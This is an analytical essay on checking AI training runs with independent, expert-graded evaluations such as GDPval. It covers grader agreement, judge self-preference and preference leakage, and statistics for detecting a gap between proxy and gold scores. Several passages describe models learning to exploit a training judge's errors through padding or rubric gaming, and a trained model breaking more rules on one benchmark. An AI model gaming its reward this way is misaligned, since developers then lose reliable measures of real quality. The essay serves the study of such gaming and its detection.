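Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number: 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if they prefer the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable, $H_1$ and $H_2$, agreement is one minus the average distance between their verdicts:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\,1 - |H_1 - H_2|\,\right]$$

If one concierge rates an attempt "better", another "as good as" and a third "worse", the three pairs of graders score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so agreement on that attempt is 33%. If two say "better" and one says "as good as", the pairs score 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and agreement is 67%. The experts' agreement averaged 70.8% over all the attempts.

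That is lower than it sounds, since graders who picked the winner by coin toss would agree 50% of the time. One expert's verdict on one deliverable is weak evidence, so a developer should hesitate to change a training run because of it. The average of many verdicts can still be informative if the graders' mistakes are not all in the same direction.

Agreement also depends on how much the two pieces of work differ in quality. The experts agreed most about the weaker models, and Patwardhan and colleagues say this is because those models' work is easier to tell from a human's. Some of that agreement is expected by chance. GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, won 12.5% of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked it at random that often would agree 78% of the time. Two checkpoints from one training run are usually close in quality, so agreement when comparing them may well be below 71%.

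OpenAI also had a second group of experts review the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. In about 23% of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's deliverable to be better. In about 29%, they rated it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% rated catastrophic, a category for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or insulting a customer. The most common rating was that the work was usable but weaker than the human's.

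A loss can mean anything from a slightly thin report to dangerous advice, so two checkpoints could have the same win rate while one makes far more dangerous errors. It seems well worth asking graders to rate the severity of each loss, since they will already have read the work.

OpenAI also grouped the experts' written reasons and found that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Gemini and Grok often failed to deliver promised files. In a check on a training run, such reasons can show what the training judge is missing. If lawyers keep complaining about boilerplate in the model's memos while the judge's scores for them rise every week, the developer knows which criteria to look at first.

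### The scores so far

OpenAI published the first results on September 25, 2025, when the best model roughly matched the professionals in just under half of comparisons. Scores rose quickly after that:

| Date | Model | Win-or-tie rate | Graders, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | professionals |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 70.9% | professionals |
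| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | professionals |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | not stated |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | not stated |

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) credits its result to "expert human judges". The ICLR slides give about 74% for the top model, which matches GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 came out on March 5, 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) do not mention who did the grading where they give their GDPval scores.

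OpenAI did not state in its announcements whether people or its automated grader graded these models. People may well have done it, since the measure kept its name and format, and OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) says that the automated grader was not yet reliable enough to replace experts. But that was in September 2025, and the grader could have improved since. If OpenAI switched to it between December and March, some of the 12-point rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 could come from the switch.

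The models also ran under different conditions. OpenAI set GPT-5.4 to its highest reasoning effort and GPT-5.2 to a slightly lower one. In Patwardhan and colleagues' experiments, more reasoning effort raised GPT-5's score by up to 6.1 points, and a prompt telling it to check its files carefully raised the score by five points. GPT-5.2 also had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. These differences are legitimate, since customers get the tools as well, but they make the series a poor guide to what training alone achieved. In a gold check, every checkpoint should have the same prompt, tools and reasoning effort.

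Another reason for caution about the rise is that OpenAI doesn't say whether it trained later models to do better on GDPval. In the original announcement, OpenAI reported training an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could improve on GDPval, and it did.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reported scores on GDPval-AA v2, a variant of GDPval from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, instead of a win rate against professionals. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, scored 1,747.8, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 1,759.6 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,493.7. These are Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. On the usual scale, the 12-point difference between Sol and Fable 5 means that Fable 5 would win about 52% of their comparisons, and Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the two as similar.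 OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify whether people or models made the judgments behind the ratings.

By September 2026, GDPval no longer appeared in the launch tables. The table of professional benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* includes web browsing, computer-aided design and two internal sets of design and data science tasks, but neither version of GDPval. OpenAI gives no reason for the omission, though the April scores suggest one.

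### Why a human opponent stops separating good models

Five of the six models in OpenAI's April table scored between 80.3% and 84.9%. GPT-5.5 Pro, the more expensive version of GPT-5.5, scored 82.3%, below the ordinary version's 84.9%, although it did better on the hardest mathematics test and on web browsing. Comparison with a human deliverable probably can no longer distinguish such strong models, though Pro may be worse at office work.

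The reason is partly arithmetic. Suppose a new version of a model would beat the old one in 60% of direct comparisons, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. In the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for paired comparisons, each contestant has a single strength, and the odds that one beats another are the ratio of their strengths. The new version's odds against any third opponent are then also 1.5 times the old version's:

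$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = 1.5 \times \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1 - p_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of beating the human deliverable. The same improvement moves the score by very different amounts, depending on where it starts:

| Old win rate against the human | New win rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | +10.0 points |
| 85% | 89.5% | +4.5 points |
| 95% | 96.6% | +1.6 points |

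The ratings for GPT-5.6 show how comparison with human deliverables can make a very large gain look modest. On the usual Elo scale, Sol's 254-point lead over GPT-5.5 means that it would win about 81% of direct comparisons between the two. The same improvement could raise GPT-5.5's score against human deliverables only from 84.9% to about 96%.

Disagreement between graders makes this worse. If all disagreement came from random mistakes, 70.8% agreement would mean that each grader picks the wrong deliverable about 18% of the time. A model whose work was better on every task would then win only 82% of comparisons. The real ceiling is probably higher, because people make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is much better. GPT-4o's 12.5% is evidence of that, since even a model whose work was worse on every task would win 18% if graders erred that often. Still, no matter how much a model improves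 with training, it will lose some comparisons because of graders' mistakes and differences of taste.

Patwardhan and colleagues point out that their method has no upper limit as long as someone keeps replacing the human deliverables with work by stronger models.

### Choosing an opponent for a training run

For an expert-graded check, the natural comparison is between the trained model and the same model before training. The developer wants to know whether the work has improved, and graders can answer that directly by comparing the old work with the new. If neither is better, the trained model should win about half the time.

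With a human opponent, the developer has to estimate two win rates and subtract one from the other, which combines the random error in both. For the model that beats its old version 60% of the time, and whose old version beat professionals 85% of the time, the developer would need about nine times as many comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model to see the improvement as clearly as by comparing the two versions directly. If the developer already knew the old version's win rate against professionals very precisely, they would still need about twice as many.

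In at least one test, OpenAI compared a new model's work with an earlier model's. On a set of presentation requests, human raters preferred GPT-5.4's work to GPT-5.2's 68.0% of the time. This clearly shows a gain between the two models, though OpenAI doesn't say whether the raters were professionals.

Comparing a model directly with its earlier version can't show whether its work is good. A model that used to submit no file and now submits a poor one will win every such comparison, even though a client couldn't use the file. In Mehta and colleagues' experiment, a direct comparison could have shown a large gain just from the tasks that had earned no credit before training. A human deliverable provides a fixed standard and also allows comparisons with other developers' models and with checks made months earlier.

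I would be wary of comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it. A model can win a series of these comparisons while its work moves further from what clients want, because graders may reward a different quality each time. GDPval's graders liked Claude Opus 4.1 for its layout and GPT-5 for its accuracy, so the Bradley–Terry model's assumption that preferences between deliverables reflect a single scale of strength doesn't always hold. Comparing every checkpoint with the same untrained model avoids the problem until the trained model wins nearly every time. The developer then needs a stronger opponent, preferably one it has already compared with the untrained model.

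For most training runs, it makes sense to have graders mainly compare the trained model's work with the untrained model's, and to include the human deliverable in a smaller share of tasks. On those tasks, graders could rank all three deliverables together.

### What to ask the graders

**How should ties count?** This sounds like a detail, but it can change the result a great deal. OpenAI scored three models in three ways:

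| Way of counting | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% |
| Clear wins only | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% |
| No ties allowed | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% |

If ties count as successes, GPT-5.2 Thinking scores 32 points higher than GPT-5. More than half of that rise comes from ties with the human, which went from 3.3% of comparisons to 21.1%. Counting ties also shrinks GPT-5.2 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 Thinking from 10.2 points to 3.2.

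Counting ties as successes is reasonable when a model is compared with a professional, because work as good as a professional's should satisfy a client. But it is misleading when the comparison is with the untrained model. Two identical models that tied in 20% of comparisons would each have a win-or-tie rate of 60%, which a developer might mistake for progress. Counting each tie as half a win keeps the score at 50% when nothing has changed. In OpenAI's results, making graders choose a winner gives scores within a point of what half credit would give. Half credit seems better because it lets graders record ties, and a large number of ties is useful information.

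**Should experts rank the work or mark it against a rubric?** GDPval's task writers also wrote detailed rubrics, which OpenAI says make the grading more consistent and transparent. Rubric marks show where a deliverable fell short and whether the training judge scored it too high. But rubric marks alone would have made Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong judge look like a success, even though the trained model won only when the rubric was in view.

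Graders should rank the deliverables before seeing any rubric, because people tend to focus on whatever criteria they are given. Afterwards the same graders can mark the deliverables against the training rubric. If they prefer the old memo but give the new one higher marks, the rubric is probably incomplete. If their marks are well below the judge's, the judge's marks are too high.

GDPval's experts see only the deliverable, not how the model made it, just as a client would. This keeps the comparison blind, since a log of tool calls would show which deliverable came from a model. It also spares lawyers and nurses from reading hundreds of lines of commands.

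However, some faults are hard to find in a finished file. An expert might not notice an invented figure in a well-made report, like the content that the Accio Team's agent made up. The log would show that the model never opened the source. Someone with technical knowledge could read the logs for a sample of deliverables after the experts have given their verdicts. If the experts heard about the logs before then, the comparison would no longer be blind.

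GDPval also leaves out revision. The model gets one request and returns one deliverable, with no client to answer questions or ask for changes. If training includes several rounds of feedback, the evaluation should too, although graders would then need a way to give both models equivalent feedback.

### A second test with much lower scores

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) also depends on people's judgments of finished work. AI agents attempt freelance projects that professionals had been paid to do, and the score is the share of projects on which people judge the agent's result to be at least as good as the professional's. The best agent in the paper scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

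The index's standard is worded almost the same as GDPval's, but Claude Opus 4.1 reached 47.6% on GDPval only a month before the best agent scored 2.5% on the index. Models didn't get worse in that month, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks and the grading.

GDPval's tasks are unusually tidy. Reviewers revised them until another professional could finish the work with the material provided. Patwardhan and colleagues also excluded work that depends on proprietary software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Clients who hire a freelancer have no reason to remove these difficulties. When the researchers cut GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length on average, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context.

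Task length probably also matters. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. A freelance project can take days and have several parts, and a failure in any one of them can make the whole project unusable. Freelancers also sell a lot of video, animation and 3D work, which was harder for the agents of 2025 than writing a report.

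Grading mistakes may account for some of the rest. Suppose a model matches professionals on 2.5% of tasks, but graders pick the wrong side 15% of the time. The model would appear to succeed on about 17% of tasks, since nearly all the mistakes would be in its favor. A score of 2.5% is possible only if graders wrongly pass at most about one project in forty. Either most failures on the index must have been obvious in 2025, or the graders must have been very strict.

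For the same reason, agreement figures for the two tests aren't comparable. Two graders who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree on 95% of all projects. At a pass rate of 41.3%, they would agree on only 52%. So high agreement between graders in 2025 would be weak evidence that they could judge the much closer cases today's agents produce.

Both scores depend on which tasks the researchers chose, so neither measures the share of human work that AI can do. For a gold check, it matters more whether the test can distinguish one version of a model from another. The index couldn't do this well in 2025, when an improvement that raised the odds of success by half would have moved the score only from 2.5% to 3.7%. By November 2026, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra were 20 points apart on the index, while five models were within five points of each other in the April GDPval scores.

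When choosing tasks, a developer can try a few kinds of work on the untrained model and prefer those where professionals find the results mixed, which leaves room for the work to get better or worse. It should choose by kind of task and not drop single tasks after one bad verdict. When graders agree 71% of the time, a task may look hopeless only because the first grader happened to judge the work harshly.

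## Keeping the check independent of training

A check can only detect errors that it doesn't share with the training reward. As before, treat each score as true quality plus a bias. If the developer subtracts the change in the check's score from the change in the training score, the quality cancels, and only the biases remain:

$$\text{measured gap}_t = \Delta b^{\text{reward}}_t - \Delta b^{\text{check}}_t$$

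Here $\Delta b$ is the change in a score's bias since training began. In the lease memo example, padding opened a gap of 0.2. If the check also rewards half of the padding, the measured gap is only 0.1, and if it rewards all of it, the measured gap is zero and the run looks like a success.

A constant bias in the check doesn't affect the measured gain. The developer needs to consider how training could raise both the reward and the score on the check without improving the work. That depends on whether the reward and the check use the same judge, criteria, tasks or suppliers, and on who gains from a good result.

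### The same judge

GDPval has an automated grader that anyone can use in place of experts. Patwardhan and colleagues built it by training GPT-5 to compare deliverables as professionals do. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

The five-point difference is larger than it looks. If random mistakes caused all the disagreement, the grader would pick the wrong deliverable about 26% of the time, compared with 18% for an expert. These figures also leave out 12 of the 220 public tasks, which the grader couldn't grade reliably, for example because it had no internet access.

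Unlike random mistakes, a consistent bias doesn't average out over many tasks. The grader agreed less with experts on the work of capable OpenAI models. Some of that is normal, since experts also agree less with each other about good work. But the grader's agreement with experts came closest to the experts' agreement with each other on other developers' models, which suggests that the difficulty of judging good work wasn't the only cause. Patwardhan and colleagues point to self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own output, which Panickssery, Bowman and Feng described in 2024.

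Their agreement measure can't confirm this, because it uses the absolute difference between the two verdicts. A grader that gave GPT-5 too many wins could have the same agreement as one that gave it too few. To find the direction, one has to keep the sign:

$$D_t = \text{mean}(A_t - H_t)$$

$A_t$ is the automated grader's verdict on a deliverable from checkpoint $t$, and $H_t$ is an expert's verdict on the same deliverable, both scored as in the agreement measure. A positive $D_t$ means the grader scores the model's work too highly.

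In later work, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. It also found harmful self-preference, mostly on questions that the judge had got wrong. This is worrying because a check on training needs to find the flaws that the judge would also have produced. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favor models trained on text from the judge or a related model. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents*, for instance, trained its agents on runs by GLM-5.3, so another GLM model would be a poor choice to judge them.

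When a judge compares a trained model with its untrained version, a constant self-preference mostly cancels because both deliverables come from the same model family. The bias becomes a problem if training makes the work more like the judge's own, which could happen when that judge supplies the reward.

Testing for this requires a modest number of expert verdicts at two checkpoints. Suppose the grader scores the model at 0.50 before training and 0.70 after, while the experts give 0.50 and 0.55. $D_t$ has changed by 0.15, so three quarters of the gain on the automated grader is bias. If $D_t$ does not change, the grader is probably good enough for that run, although it could still go wrong later.

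A judge can influence the result even when it supplies no reward. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues had GPT-5 pick the best of four attempts at each task. If a grader built on GPT-5 had then scored those picks, the same biases would have affected both the selection and the scores. They reported human preferences instead.

### The same criteria

Researchers now often use a model to grade work against GDPval's official rubrics, as Pan and colleagues and Mehta and colleagues did. *Scaling Verifiable Environments* also reports the official rubric score, on 201 of the 220 public tasks. Its smaller agent's score rose from 45.5 to 73.6 after imitation training.

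That figure is a rubric score, so it isn't comparable to the 74.1% win-or-tie rate against professionals that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Pro. The two measures share a name and most of their tasks, but comparing them makes the small agent seem to have nearly caught up. On the rubric score, an untrained 27-billion-parameter Qwen model already gets 79.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol gets 90.1.

The rubrics also give little attention to some of what professionals care about. The researchers sorted the criteria into five groups and measured how often the 27-billion-parameter model met them:

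| Group | Share of criteria | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content coverage | 86.6% | 77.4% | 83.4% |
| Numerical claims | 5.9% | 64.6% | 72.8% |
| Visual and layout quality | 4.2% | 74.1% | 87.1% |
| Reasoning and argument | 2.2% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| Consistency between sources | 1.2% | 86.4% | 92.2% |

GDPval's experts rejected GPT-5's work mainly for formatting errors. Here, a 13-point improvement in layout raises the overall share of criteria met by only about half a point. A model that learned to include more of the expected content but got worse at presenting it would score higher on this measure, and on most training rubrics for the same reason.

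The table also shows that the share of criteria met rose by about 6.4 points when every criterion counts equally, but the official weighted score rose by only 3.0. The model may have gained mostly on criteria that carry little weight. Averaging by task instead of by criterion could also explain some of the difference.

A developer can test whether the evaluation shares criteria with the training reward by asking a second professional to write a new rubric for the same tasks without seeing the old one. If the model gains much more on the old rubric than on the new one, training has taught it to satisfy the old rubric. A stricter test is to have experts rank the outputs blind, without a rubric.

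Another remedy is to add a check that isn't in any task's rubric. Artificial Analysis and the legal AI company Harvey run a legal benchmark of 120 private tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page describes the latest version of this legal benchmark, in which a memo that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it makes a material claim that its source documents don't support. This rule would catch many of the false claims in long answers that meet many criteria, although three judges still grade the answers.

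### GDPval-AA and its judges

GDPval-AA, also from Artificial Analysis, uses GDPval's tasks but compares whole deliverables instead of marking them against rubrics. Each model works with a command line and a web browser. Judges compare pairs of deliverables without knowing which models made them, and the results become Elo ratings.

The judges are models. In the first version, Gemini 3 Pro decided every comparison, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*. Gemini 3 Pro ranked GPT-5.2 first and Claude Opus 4.5 second, so any preference for Google's models wasn't strong enough to put one of them on top. In June 2026, a rotating panel of three frontier models replaced the single judge, according to the wiki page *GDPval-AA v2* on systems-analysis.ru. The GPT-5.6 ratings that OpenAI published in July therefore came from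 model judges.

According to the same wiki page, version 2 placed human experts' deliverables at roughly 1,000 on its scale. GPT-5.5's rating of 1,493.7 therefore implies that it would beat the experts about 94% of the time (odds of about 17 to 1), whereas OpenAI had reported that it won or tied 84.9% of comparisons (about 6 to 1). The judges may not be the cause of this gap, since the models had different tools in the two tests and ratings far from 1,000 depend on chains of comparisons between models. But the gap is also what one would expect if model judges favored the way models write.

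The current version, 2.1, fixes the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash a rating of 1,600. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. Each rating has a margin of about 26 points, so the order of these three is unreliable. Artificial Analysis describes the comparisons as blind but doesn't name the current judges on the benchmark's page. Without knowing who they are, a developer can't rule out having used the same judge in training.

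### Written by experts, graded by models

Many benchmarks of professional work are promoted as written by experts, but most of them use a model for the grading, which is the part that matters for a check on judged rewards.

Professionals in healthcare and finance wrote the 130 tasks in *DAYJOB* and the rubrics for grading them, with a median of 47.5 criteria per healthcare task and 57.5 per finance task. Claude Opus 4.8 marks the work, and an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with scores of 24.7% in healthcare and 23.9% in finance, compared with 11.6% and 21.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The paper reports no comparison between the judge's marks and a person's.

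With so many criteria, even a slight self-preference in the judge could explain the lead. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 1% of criteria in flawless work by a Claude model and 2.6% in flawless work by GPT-6 Astra. In healthcare, 62% of the flawless Claude attempts would pass and only 29% of the others, which would by itself double Claude's score relative to GPT-6 Astra's. But the same bias would have an even larger effect in finance, where the rubrics are longer, and Opus 5.5 is only 11% ahead there in relative terms. A uniform bias of that size therefore seems unlikely, unless GPT-6 Astra's finance work was much better than Claude's, but a smaller bias could easily go unnoticed.

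*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same type with 70 professional questions about spreadsheets. Its rubrics penalize excess better than most. More than a quarter of the 791 criteria forbid something, such as listing a tenancy that doesn't qualify. Surge AI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps 67 of the questions private. A single judge model grades every attempt.

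A model also grades the work in APEX-Agents and HealthBench. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists HealthBench Professional under the same heading, which suggests that a model grades it too. The original GDPval is the exception, since professionals both wrote the tasks and graded the work.

Expert-written tests are still useful checks because their tasks are realistic and their criteria can differ greatly from those in training. But no professional reads the finished work, so nobody can point out when a memo meets every criterion and is still useless.

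### The same tasks and suppliers

The companies that build these tests also sell training data. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, November 2026) reports the results of Surge AI training NVIDIA's open model on Surge's own expert-built tasks. Mehta and Chen ran reinforcement learning separately on five datasets, covering software, instruction following, office tools, charts and documents. Hidden tests supplied the reward for software, and GPT-6.1 Sol judged the model's work on the other four.

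Training and testing can be very close, as they were in the document run. GPT-6.1 Sol graded the training answers using the grading prompt from GDP.pdf, Surge's benchmark of questions about long professional documents, and then graded the answers to the benchmark itself. Mehta and Chen had first removed every training task whose document matched one in the benchmark. The share of answers that met every criterion rose from 10.4% to 24.2%, a gain of 13.8 points (95% interval 7.8 to 20.2).

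Since the documents differ, the model can't have memorized the answers. The researchers also searched for copied text in the benchmark's questions and rubrics, and at most 5.8% of any item's eight-word sequences appeared in the training data. The search found passages they had planted to test it. However, it can only find shared wording. If the same company's experts agree on what belongs in a good answer, their training and test rubrics can match without sharing a sentence.

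Correcting a test can also link it to training. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude agents audited the GDP.pdf rubrics using both models' answers. Mehta and Chen then dropped 49 criteria as broken and had 27 others marked again with clearer instructions, which raised the measured gain from 13.8 to 18.6 points. The corrections may well be right, but the lower figure is safer because one of the auditors was also the training judge.

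The best evidence that the document training taught something real comes from AutomationBench, a test of office software use that another group built. The document-trained model had never used such software in training, yet its pass rate rose from 13.5% to 21.5%. Programs grade the test, so no judge could have inflated this gain. However, the share of tasks in which the model broke at least one rule also rose, from 34.7% to 40.0%. For the model trained on office tools, whose reward penalized forbidden changes, that share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%.

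The instruction-following run allows a comparison between graders at different distances from training. The last column gives the factor by which the odds of success rose, since equal improvements move low and high scores by different amounts:

| Test | Grader | Before | After | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks from the training set | GPT-6.1 Sol, the training judge | 40.2% | 51.8% | ×1.60 |
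| ComplexConstraints | Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 35.5% | ×1.47 |
| MultiChallenge | Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.3% | 66.6% | ×1.43 |
| AdvancedIF | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50.6% | 58.3% | ×1.37 |
| IFBench | programs | 72.3% | 76.8% | ×1.27 |

The gain gets smaller as the grader becomes less similar to the training judge, which is what a shared bias would produce. But the tasks also change with the grader, and most of the differences between the gains are within their uncertainty. To separate the effect of a shared bias from the effect of different tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 would have to grade the held-out training tasks as well. Mehta and Chen had a second judge grade the same work on one office benchmark, and the gain barely changed, from 12.8 to 13.1 points, but both judges came from OpenAI.

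Who supplies the test seems to matter little, at least for charts. With the same judge, the chart-trained model gained 11.2 points on Surge's benchmark and 6.45 on another group's. It started from a much higher score on the second, and its odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.57 on both. A developer can run this comparison for any supplier by buying a small set of similar tasks from a competitor, but should check who wrote them. Mehta and Chen count AdvancedIF among the eight benchmarks built by other groups, but note that Surge's experts wrote its prompts and rubrics for Meta.

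The software around the model can also tie the check to training. The coding model gained 6.3 points on Terminal-Bench in the agent software it had trained with, but only 1.6 points in different software, and that smaller gain could be chance. The chart model's 11.2-point gain shrank to 0.2 when it had no tools. The larger gains may still hold for customers who use the same setup as in training, but a check run only in that setup can overstate what other customers will get.

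The study gives good evidence that training improved how the model finds and checks information, and some of that evidence doesn't depend on a judge. But because no professionals graded any of the work, the study can't show whether an analyst would prefer the new answers.

Keeping a check's tasks secret helps keep them out of training. Any developer could train on GDPval's 220 public tasks, deliberately or not. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight in its main index to held-out test sets "to prevent gaming". In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed GDPval-AA from the index and raised to 60% the share based on private tasks or answers. A developer's own gold check also needs secrecy, because its tasks are much less useful once the training team has seen them.

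### The same interests

Developers usually pay for the checks on their own models. Blind grading limits the resulting bias in the verdicts, because graders who don't know which model produced a deliverable can't easily favor their client. OpenAI paid for GDPval's experts and still published a table with Anthropic's model at the top. A developer can more easily favor its own model through decisions around the grading, such as which checkpoint to grade and which results to publish.

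Choosing the checkpoint that experts grade highest can show a gain even when the model hasn't improved. Suppose ten checkpoints are all exactly as good as the untrained model, and experts compare each with it 100 times. Each win rate has a standard error of five points, so the best of the ten will come out at about 58% on average. A developer who reports only that checkpoint will be reporting a chance result as an improvement. Developers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint before the experts start, or by having them grade the winner again on new tasks. *DAYJOB* and *GDP.xlsx* (Garre and colleagues) both ask developers not to use their tasks for training or for choosing checkpoints.

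Surge AI sells the kind of data that its Nemotron study tested, so it benefits from publishing a good result. To their credit, Mehta and Chen list every other evaluation of the same five models, including several with no clear gain. Readers usually can't tell whether a company has listed every evaluation. A written plan helps if it fixes the tasks, checkpoints and counting method before the run, and if someone outside the training team holds a copy.

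Outside evaluators could make the check more independent. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

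These arrangements address who decides on publication, but they don't appear to commit either company to an outside check of its training rewards. METR's November assessment of Anthropic was about how much AI is speeding up the company's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An evaluator with this sort of access might be able to compare reward curves with samples of the work, if its agreed scope allowed, but it would still need lawyers, nurses and accountants to read the samples.

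### Is a judge from another developer independent enough?

Experts are slow and expensive, and there is no obvious reason why a strong model from a different developer would share the training judge's quirks. There is decent evidence for relying on such a model. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) found that rankings of models from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy, where known answers make accuracy measurable. This suggests that such comparisons do not mostly reward style. In the Nemotron study, most of the instruction-following gain also remained when an Anthropic judge replaced an OpenAI one.

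But ranking different models is easier than checking a training run. A set of models usually includes some that are much better than others, and none of them has been trained on the judge's scores. In a training run, the differences between versions of the model are small, and the model has had thousands of chances to learn what a model judge scores highly. Professional work also lacks the known answers that made Remeli and Hardt's test possible.

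The choice of judge can also decide the result. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna reached opposite verdicts on the science model, and neither judge's developer had trained that model. A panel would have exposed the disagreement but not settled it. Even when a panel is unanimous, as the reference panels in the training experiments often were, its members may agree because they were trained on much of the same text, including one another's output.

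A developer can measure how many errors two judges share by collecting 100 criteria that the training judge credited and experts rejected, then having the second judge mark the same work. If the second judge rejects 80 of them, it can detect most of the inflation, but if it rejects only 40, it shares more than half of the training judge's errors, even if a different company made it. The sample should come from late in training, when the model has had time to learn to exploit the errors that the judges share.

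A second developer's judge is therefore a reasonable way to find tricks that work on one judge, and it is cheap enough to use often. I would not rely on it to show that the work itself has improved unless experts have recently confirmed its verdicts on the same kind of work. The table sets out how much each step away from the training setup adds:

| Check | What it can detect | What it can still miss |
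|---|---|---|
| Training judge and rubric style, new tasks | Gains that don't carry over | The judge's errors and missing criteria |
| Another developer's judge, same rubric | Credit that only the training judge would give | Errors that models share, and missing criteria |
| Another developer's judge, no rubric | Some padding and missing criteria | Tastes that models share |
| Professionals, same rubric | Wrong credit, including errors that models share | Missing criteria |
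| Professionals ranking blind, no rubric | Gains that don't make the work better | Faults hidden in a finished file, and selective reporting |
| The same, with outsiders choosing checkpoints and publishing | Selective choice and reporting | Faults hidden in a finished file |

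## How many tasks and graders a check needs

Even a fully independent check can miss a gap if it covers too few tasks, because experts' verdicts vary by chance. Before paying for grading, a developer should work out the smallest change the check could detect.

### Putting both scores on one scale

Because a rubric fraction and a win rate are on different scales, a common solution is to divide each gain by the standard deviation of that score across tasks:

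$$\widehat{\text{gap}}_t = \frac{\bar P_t - \bar P_0}{s_P} - \frac{\bar G_t - \bar G_0}{s_G}$$

The bars denote averages over the same held-out tasks. $s_P$ and $s_G$ are the standard deviations of the untrained model's proxy and gold scores.

Suppose the judge's average score rises from 0.50 to 0.62. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, that is a gain of 0.6 standard deviations. Over the same period, the win rate against professionals rises from 50% to 55%. A single win-or-lose verdict has a standard deviation of 0.5 when wins and losses are equally common, so the expert-graded (gold) gain is 0.1 standard deviations. The gap between the two gains is 0.5 standard deviations.

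The size of the gap depends partly on how many people grade each task. Averaging nine grades per task would reduce $s_G$ to about 0.31 (on an assumption explained below). For the same work, the five-point gain would then count as 0.16 and the gap would be 0.44. The developer should therefore keep the number of grades and both divisors fixed throughout the run. It should also check how much gold gain comes with each unit of proxy gain. If the first 0.6 of proxy gain brings 0.1 of gold gain and the next 0.6 brings none, the judge's score has stopped tracking quality, whatever the units.

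Nearly all the uncertainty in the gap comes from the gold gain. The judge can mark dozens of attempts at every task, so its average might have a standard error of only 0.02 standard deviations. With one expert verdict on each of 220 tasks in each of two rounds, the gold gain has a standard error of about 0.095. If the two errors are independent, the gap's standard error is 0.097, and marking more attempts with the judge would barely reduce it.

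In the example, the 95% interval for the gap is 0.5 ± 0.19, which excludes zero. The interval for the gold gain is 0.1 ± 0.19, which includes zero. This check could show that the judge exaggerates the improvement, but not whether the work got better.

### The margin of error on a win rate

Several grades on one task carry less information than the same number of grades on different tasks, because a task that suits the model tends to get good grades from everyone. For $n$ tasks with $m$ grades each, the standard error of the win rate $p$ is:

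$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} \times \frac{1+(m-1)\rho}{m}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between two grades on the same task. If $\rho$ is 0, a second grade on a task is as useful as a grade on a new task. If $\rho$ is 1, the second grade only repeats the first.

If each of GDPval's 220 public tasks is graded once and the win rate is 50%, the standard error is 3.4 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or ±6.6 points.

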